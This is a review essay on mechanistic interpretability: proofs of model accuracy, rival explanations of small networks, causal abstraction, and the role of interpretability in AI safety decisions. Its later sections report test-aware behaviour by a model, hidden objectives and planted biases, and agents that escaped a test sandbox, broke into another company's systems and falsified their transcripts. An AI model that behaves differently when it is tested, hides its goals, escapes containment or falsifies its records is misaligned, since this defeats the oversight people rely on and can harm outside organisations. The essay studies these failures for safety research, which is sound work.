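Wu and colleagues judged the accounts by a stricter standard, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. By this standard, a researcher who understands a network should be able to use that understanding to write a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real accuracy.

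The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever its weights. The programmer uses the explanation to choose which shortcuts the program takes. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but may be useless, for example "accuracy is at least 0 per cent".

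Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. This gives a perfect guarantee, but it treats the network as a black box and would work equally well on one that had memorised every answer. Similarly, someone could check that two odd numbers below 100 always add up to an even number by trying all 2,500 ordered pairs. The equation

(2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1)

proves it for all odd numbers at once and also shows why it is true. Someone who has only checked the list can't say what would happen with larger numbers. In the same way, someone who has only run a network on every input knows that it works, but can't say how it works or what would happen if a part of it changed.

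Gross and colleagues tested their standard on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. From the network's structure, they showed that if it answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also do so on the rest, which greatly reduced the number of cases to check. They could shorten the proof further because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

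| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70% |
| Use the full explanation, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 2 million | 35% |

The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because the explanation fits the network only approximately. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, as they should if the guarantee measures understanding. But the last two rows differ mainly in mathematical technique, so the guarantee also depends on the prover's skill.

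*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Simplicity here means a short calculation for a computer, which is not always an explanation a person can grasp. Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

The method was more informative for the card-shuffling networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 of them and, using their own account, could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy for any network. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the coset account, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Their own account also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and when they investigated, they found that many of these departed from it in ways they had not noticed before.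 They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, a much more precise claim than ablation had allowed.

### Why proofs are hard to scale

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, so a proof about a language model would have to rely on an explanation of how the model works.

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small errors accumulate. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the mismatches could combine. For example, 100 errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 10 if their signs are random. When the researchers approximated each of several matrices in their network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee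 useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel.

One response, which Gross and colleagues suggest for future work, is to give up certainty and estimate what typically happens. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that theorists of training similarly emphasise accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees. Such estimates would make larger networks easier to analyse, but could miss a rare and serious failure.

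A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Addition has one, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a fair summary. Researchers could still prove narrower claims about a language model, for example that it closes every bracket it opens.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion that avoids this second obstacle by comparing an explanation with the network itself instead of with the right answers. The explanation must describe every part of the network well enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error, and the shortest explanation that does this is the best. Gauderis and colleagues want computers to search for such explanations by reorganising a network into simpler parts without changing what it does. The criterion could apply to a network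 of any size, but small errors in every part can add up to a large error in the whole. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that the complexity of an explanation depends on who is reading it.

### How well do we understand the addition network?

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied passes most of the tests of understanding proposed so far. Researchers can predict its scores from a formula, disable it by removing particular frequencies, keep it working with only those frequencies, and match most of its units to steps in the calculation. The account is also intelligible, since anyone who follows it can see why the network needs several circles without doing the calculation.

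The explanation does less well on the strictest test. Yip and colleagues used it to prove an upper limit on the perceptron's error in a Pizza network without running every input. The limit was between 48 and 70 per cent, but the real error was at most 5 per cent. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

Some researchers therefore still deny that the explanation is complete. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully comprehending how transformers do modular addition "remains challenging", particularly in theory. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject the Clock, the method that Zhong and colleagues attributed to Nanda and colleagues. But the revisions have mostly concerned how the network combines the two numbers. None has overturned the finding that it represents numbers as waves at a few frequencies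 and chooses the answer where the waves agree.

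## Can rival explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers disagreed about how networks do modular addition, but their accounts often predicted the same answers. Biologists had met a similar problem in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that produces a fast and a slow stomach rhythm and whose wiring is known. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* reports that in the fast rhythm, three pacemaker neurons fire together and rhythmically inhibit other neurons, which therefore fire at different times.

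### One rhythm, many settings

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. They found that versions with widely different settings could produce almost indistinguishable activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that, in a collection of simplified model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, seven of the 15 settings each covered more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

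This makes it risky to average measurements from several animals. Suppose a circuit works only when two of its settings multiply to 16. One crab has 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a circuit with the average settings fails. Similarly, in realistic models, averaging the settings of many neurons that fire one pulse per burst can produce a neuron that fires three.

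Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how real ones are built. Their doubt was reasonable, because a simulation shows only that different circuits could work, not that animals have them. Measurements are better evidence, and Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many important settings of the ganglion vary two- to sixfold. Marder suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

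Marder's group also changed the crabs' temperature, acidity and potassium levels. All the animals coped well with large changes, but under extreme ones their rhythms broke down in ways that revealed the hidden differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains why such experiments help. A circuit has many more settings than its rhythm has measurable properties, so researchers cannot infer the settings from the rhythm alone. Injecting current into a cell can shift the timing of the rhythm, and the shift depends on how strongly the cells are connected.

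A modeller can also estimate the whole range of values that fit the data instead of looking for a single best answer. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this for 31 settings. The general explanation, that pacemakers set the other cells' timing by inhibiting them, can hold for every crab even though no single set of values does.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

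Each crab still has only one set of settings at a time. Incompatible explanations of the same network that all pass the tests are more troubling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. An algorithm could calculate this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

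The researchers first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers. Then they tried to label the remaining units with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations and together produced the output. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

A single unit can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on and 2 when both are on. The unit computes OR if we count 1 as "high" and AND if we count it as "low". Either label is acceptable if the other units supply the information it leaves out.

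They also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms and searched the network for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers intervened. This test is stricter, but they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the number of units per layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to about 3,700 with the algorithm method. The circuit method did not find exactly one explanation in any network.

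These networks allow unusually many explanations, because exclusive or has only four possible inputs and the larger networks have more units than they need. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Many of the 45,000 rival explanations probably differ only in where they divide "high" from "low", and nobody disputes the arithmetic the network performs. Even so, "this unit computes OR" is a claim about the network, and the tests gave it no more support than "this unit computes AND".

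*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why rival explanations arise. If many descriptions fit the same observations, researchers can restrict the kinds of description they accept. If a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions.

### Matching interventions

Méloux and colleagues' stricter test comes from causal abstraction, a theory in which a simple algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on both give matching results.

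Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One unit, h, computes x + y, another unit, k, carries z, and the output is h + k. There are two candidate algorithms:

- Algorithm A calculates S = x + y, then S + z.
- Algorithm B calculates T = y + z, then x + T.

Both explanations give the right total for every input, so we can't tell which one the network uses by comparing totals. Instead, we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace an intermediate result with the value it has when the inputs are 10, 20 and 30.

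| System | What we replace | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | S: 3 becomes 30 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| Algorithm B | T: 5 becomes 50 | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Network | h: 3 becomes 30 | 30 + 3 = 33 |

Algorithm A passes if we match S with h. Algorithm B fails, because replacing k also gives 33 and replacing both units gives 60. In practice, researchers do this for many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

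Trained networks rarely represent a quantity in a single unit. For example, if two units had activations S + z and S − z, where z is some other quantity, neither would equal S, but their average would. Researchers therefore convert the activations into new variables, swap one of those variables, and convert back. The conversion is called an alignment map, and researchers can train it so that the results of the swaps match the explanation being tested.

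*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to groups of units until they rotated the activations, a simple linear transformation.

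### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task passes the test for any network that performs the task. The proof assumes fairly weak conditions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.

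The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies which input produced the activations and returns the values the algorithm would have calculated from that input. After the swap, it returns activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The test succeeds even though the algorithm's steps are in the map rather than the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained complicated maps on real language models, using the task of choosing between two names. With these maps, an algorithm that first determined the order of the names perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that could not do the task. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

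As Geiger and colleagues recount, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if we allow any mapping between physical states and computational steps, claims that a system performs a particular computation become trivial.

Geiger and colleagues accept that Sutter and colleagues' networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense, because the maps let researchers control the outputs. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to tell us what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the natural algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down".

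One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A complicated map failed on names that were not in its training data. But the reply is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with control, because the dictionary gives excellent control over the cases it covers.

The other obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a dictionary. But some networks seem to represent information non-linearly, and linear maps might miss it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that fixing the algorithm and the network still leaves more than one possible map.

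### Parasite features

In late 2026 some of the same researchers showed that linear maps can mislead too. The adding network shows how. Give it a third unit, j = x − y, with no outgoing connections, so that j cannot affect the output. Algorithm B now passes with a map made entirely of weighted sums:

x = (h + j)/2

T = (h − j)/2 + k

The map also keeps k as it is. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units are h = 3, k = 3 and j = −1, which gives x = 1 and T = 5. If we change T to 50 and translate back, h becomes 48 and j becomes −46, while k stays at 3. The output is 48 + 3 = 51, as algorithm B requires. The network still adds h and k, but the map relies on the idle unit j to separate x from y, and the total changes because h does.

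*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this error. A network may have one direction in its activations that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output, with no causal link between them. A linear map can connect the two, making them look like one feature that does both.

In a deliberately absurd example, researchers trained a map on a language model so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". The model had learned no such rule, yet swapping the supposed feature changed the verb as the rule predicted.

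Sutter and colleagues' other example was a plausible hypothesis, that a language model adds by carrying a one from the right-hand column, as a person does with 27 and 64. They looked for this carry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary rotations did not find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind largely worked. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model evidently did not rely much on the feature, although other parts may have compensated for its loss.

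The maps also worked on examples they had not been trained on, so Geiger and colleagues' demand for generalisation rules out parasite features only if the new cases are different enough. Sutter and colleagues suggest checking the geometry of the activations. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions of activation space that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Sutter and colleagues do not conclude that the model has no carry, since it might represent one non-linearly.

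### Is the simplest explanation true?

When several explanations fit equally well, philosophers often choose between them by explanatory virtues such as simplicity and breadth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link simplicity to understanding through compression. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They add that compression is not enough, because a compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also want each step of an explanation to match the activations at the corresponding layer, and they argue that every network has a single ideal explanation. Méloux and colleagues' results do not refute this, because one explanation could be ideal even if current tests cannot identify it.

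Gauderis and colleagues measure simplicity in bits, using a principle from statistics called minimum description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A 40-bit explanation gets ten answers wrong, and identifying each mistake takes about 10 bits, so the explanation and its corrections total about 140 bits. By this measure, a 120-bit explanation with no mistakes is better. But because researchers know the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues can set a margin of error first instead of adding the two lengths. With a margin of 1 per cent, the 40-bit explanation is better, because its errors fall within the margin and it is shorter.

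A short explanation that passes a set of tests is less likely to have passed by luck than a long one, so simplicity can count as evidence and not just a convenience. Suppose we test explanations on 20 yes-or-no predictions, and a wrong explanation has an even chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million. Only about a thousand explanations are 10 bits long, so probably no wrong one of that length would pass. About a billion are 30 bits long, so around a thousand wrong ones would pass.

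This argument works only if researchers choose the language for their explanations before seeing the results, since a convenient new word can make any description short. It also doesn't show that networks work in simple ways. The shortest account of the modular addition network's answers is "add and take the remainder", but the network computes them by combining waves. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks which generalise tend to learn compressible solutions. This gives some reason to expect their inner workings to be simple, though not necessarily in terms that people find simple.

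Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They ask why anyone should reject an explanation for using one more unit than a completely different one. If two explanations pass the same internal tests, a large difference in length is some reason to prefer the shorter one, but a difference of one unit is a reason to do another experiment.

### Different questions

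Pluralists think that several explanations of the same system can all be right because they answer different questions. Inhibition helps explain why a crab's neurons fire in turn, but explaining why one crab's rhythm fails in hot water while another's survives requires knowing the settings of each crab's circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this dependence on the question explicit by treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, to be judged on a stated set of questions.

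Méloux and colleagues anticipated this defence. They asked the same question of every explanation and allowed only one kind of simplification, but the rival explanations still differed on which steps the network performs and where. They mention that a researcher could accept these differences if the explanations predict and control the network well enough. They also point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions.

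The comparison with physics fits only some cases. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, there is little left to argue about. But algorithms A and B assign different roles to the adding network's idle unit, j, and removing j would show which is right. The network would add just as well without it, so T cannot be a step in computing the total. Pluralism is a good reason to keep explanations that answer different questions, but not explanations that give conflicting answers to the same question.

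### How many experiments would it take?

If more interventions can eliminate rivals, we might hope to eliminate all but one. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, argues that this can take an impossible number of experiments. He imagines a scientist who can silence or stimulate any set of neurons in an animal and who already has its complete wiring diagram. The scientist wants to answer questions such as these:

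- What is the smallest set of neurons that can produce the behaviour with all the others silenced?
- Which neurons belong to every set that can produce it?
- How many minimal sets of a given size abolish the behaviour when silenced?

The crab's ganglion has thirty neurons, which form about a billion possible subsets. Testing every subset at one experiment a second would take 34 years. The roundworm's 302 neurons form more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

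A long list of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard, because a clever method might skip most of them. Ramaswamy therefore shows how to turn any instance of a famously hard type of puzzle into a neural circuit, so that a fast general method for answering the question about circuits would also solve the puzzle. He concludes that the number of experiments must in general grow exponentially with the number of neurons unless P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Computer scientists widely believe that this is false. (Strictly, its falsehood would rule out only methods whose cost grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons. Ruling out everything short of exponential growth takes a stronger assumption.)

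Experimenters can do far less in practice. Most of the animals Ramaswamy considered have more neurons than seconds in their lives. A person has 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, which is too short to test each neuron once at one per second.

Researchers can experiment on artificial networks much faster, but similar limits apply. Méloux and colleagues cite proofs by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) that many questions about circuits in these networks are also computationally hard, so practical methods usually score parts one by one instead of searching every combination.

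These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every circuit, but a particular circuit may still be easy to understand. Ramaswamy acknowledges this, though he finds it worrying that his hard cases look rather simple. Knowing an extra fact about a circuit can make a question much easier to answer. For example, if silencing more neurons could never restore a lost behaviour, one experiment per neuron would reveal which neurons belong to every sufficient set. This shortcut isn't reliable in circuits with inhibition, because silencing an inhibitory neuron can restore a lost behaviour.

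Scientists can also understand a circuit without answering Ramaswamy's questions. Those who worked out the fly's compass tested a theory about it instead of searching through sets of neurons, and they did not need to know the smallest set that would work. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that an explanation has no rivals. It may be easy to find one circuit that passes the tests, particularly if thousands do, but showing that it is the only one means ruling out all the others. Méloux and colleagues could do that by enumeration only in networks with a handful of units.

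## How much understanding do decisions about AI systems require?

A company that must decide whether to release an AI model needs to know whether the model has serious faults and whether anyone can fix them. It can't wait for researchers to rule out every rival explanation of the model. This suggests that, in practice, an explanation is good enough if it lets people find faults, repair them or foresee failures that they would otherwise miss.

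The criterion resembles Lazebnik's repair standard but also requires white-box methods, which examine a model's activations or weights, to reveal something that easier black-box methods don't. Black-box methods use only the model's text output, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

Complete reverse engineering is a much larger task, since it means dividing a network into parts and explaining how they produce everything the network does. Researchers disagree about whether safety requires it.

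### A brain scan for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people need to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. His argument is largely about deception. He compares testing a model by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. People also have to find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, by trial and error. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

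Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably detect most kinds of serious problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. He bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

This goal is practical, but the plan for reaching it was to map the network in great detail. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. He concedes that a complete list of features and circuits would not by itself be enough to work out how to make a model safer.

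### The case against tracing mechanisms

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that the whole approach was a mistake. They regard networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that networks this large have short explanations.

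Their best argument is that short explanations leave out rare cases, where dangerous failures often occur. People shorten an explanation by keeping the general patterns and dropping the exceptions, but much of a model's complexity is there to handle exceptions. If an explanation is right about 99.9 per cent of a million requests a day, the remaining 1,000 might include all the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. One study found a unit in BERT that seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

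Few decisions require an explanation of a whole model, so its size matters less here. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer because nobody knows beforehand which exceptions will matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. They look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They say Amodei's MRI comparison suits this approach better, because a real MRI scan can show which brain areas are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

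### Judging research by its results

Neel Nanda, who had led the work on how a network adds numbers as angles, later headed Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In December 2025 the team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and models now act over many steps and use outside tools, which further complicates the computation. Nanda also doubts that interpretability can provide robust guarantees of safety, and has said, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

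The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models, chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards a goal involving future models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be, and it learned far more when it tried to use them for something.

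A proxy task can also test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, and then try that change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider complete reverse engineering one bet among several. They don't ask others to abandon it, but want people to judge it by what it achieves on such tasks.

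A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and many other scientists followed their curiosity without finding anything important. Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity, but they recommend exploring for a limited period before looking for a task that could test the result. In their own work they aim for two weeks, which is very little time to develop a new theory.

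*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if researchers judge it against black-box methods that need few, the work that survives will be whatever won the comparison, whether or not it increased understanding. This is a good argument about which research to fund. It has less force for a company choosing a test to run next week, which should use the test that works best.

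Anthropic's team changed its priorities a year after DeepMind's did. It had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that its colleagues increasingly need help investigating real misbehaviour. Another is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box methods may therefore catch less in future, which is a reason to develop white-box methods before they outperform black-box methods in every comparison.

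### Can a tool be useful if nobody understands the model?

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

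This meets the practical criterion, because the tests alone had not revealed the problem. Yet the researchers knew very little about how the model recognises a test or how that affects its choices. They also used the kind of method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so its success doesn't show that tracing mechanisms is useful.

The researchers still had to know what their result meant. Subtracting a direction might have damaged the model and made it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One possible check is to subtract random directions of the same size and see whether bad behaviour increases as much. Even if it increases less, 8 per cent may be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. A doctor can use a thermometer without knowing what causes a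 fever, but she has to know that it measures temperature and roughly how accurate it is.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can directly test the usefulness of their methods by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such game, which Marks and colleagues ran the same year. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data.

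Several teams found the objective, but their success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Amodei, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. There were too few teams to tell how much the tools helped.

An AI agent can repeat such an investigation many times. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An agent investigated these models with different sets of tools. Some were white-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders and steering, and others were black-box tools that varied how the agent prompted the model. The agent succeeded most often with black-box tools that used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, so by the practical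 criterion these tools did better than the white-box ones.

However, the result depends on how often the models put their biases into words. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tried to discover biases that the researchers had planted in a suite of models. It could question each model or spend two of its turns on a white-box tool. How often a model put its bias into words had a correlation of 0.79 with how often black-box auditing succeeded. A benchmark full of models that readily reveal their biases will therefore favour questioning. If Lindsey is right that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, the advantage of questioning may shrink.

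### A web agent that invents search boxes

Planted faults may differ from those that arise naturally. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a natural fault in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as it browsed live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6 per cent of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't available on the page.

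A weighted sum of the model's activations could predict these errors before the model began its answer. Given one invented and one valid action, it would rate the invented one as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. Steering the activations along the direction defined by those weights corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common the fault is. The model invents about 326 of every 1,000 actions. Steering would correct about 277 of these and spoil about 47 of the other 674, leaving 96 errors instead of 326. If a better model invented only 50 actions in 1,000 and the percentages stayed the same, steering would correct about 43 and spoil about 67, adding more errors than it removed. A corrected action may still be the wrong one, since the researchers checked only whether it was on the list, not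 whether it helped with the task.

Aghzal and colleagues were much less successful at explaining the errors. They tried strengthening or weakening particular attention heads and layers, but the best combination fixed only 8.9 per cent of the errors. They established that the list of actions influences the decision, but not which properties of the list cause the errors. The agent also did not always need the list, because in half of the valid steps it had used the same action before and could copy it from its own history if the researchers scrambled the list.

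Here the researchers can detect and repair invented actions, but they can't explain much about why the model invents them. This matters in practice because steering lost much of its effect when they slightly changed how they listed the actions. They might have foreseen this if they had known why the model invents actions. Without that knowledge, anyone who uses steering has to test it again after every change.

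Aghzal and colleagues also cite Orgad and colleagues (2026), who argue that mechanistic interpretability lacks a standard for judging whether its findings are actionable, and that few of those findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. The web agent case suggests that such a standard should include how far an improvement carries over to slightly different conditions.

### What safety judgements rest on

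In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models, including misalignment, in which a model has aims or tendencies that its makers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, none of which describes how a model works inside. They mostly concern what the models could do in secret, how much harm their known faults could cause, how likely unknown faults are, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. To support the claim that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models and with deliberately bad training, on how it trained these models, and on an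 alignment assessment. Such an assessment can include evidence about a model's internals, as the one for Sonnet 4.5 did.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

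*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two ways to argue that a misaligned model is safe enough to use: it is unable to cause serious harm, or controls would stop it. METR relied mostly on the first argument, which requires tests of what a model can do and hardly any knowledge of its internals. That argument no longer holds when models become more capable. Developers would then need stronger controls or better evidence about what a model is inclined to do. Behavioural tests may not provide reliable evidence of this if the model detects that it is being tested, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report.

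Investigators of AI incidents have also had little knowledge of models' internals to work with. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on a message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report.

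Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools for reading a model's activations. But by OpenAI's account, its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. That easier method would have been enough to prevent this incident. The case for white-box tools is stronger when people want to know why the agents acted as they did, because the transcripts may not reliably show the agents' reasons.

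Lindsey expects such questions to become more common, and cites an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. To prevent this from happening again, developers need to know whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them, because the two faults may call for different training.

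### Faults that nobody planted

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They list false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A tool that has found many known faults may give people false confidence about unknown ones.

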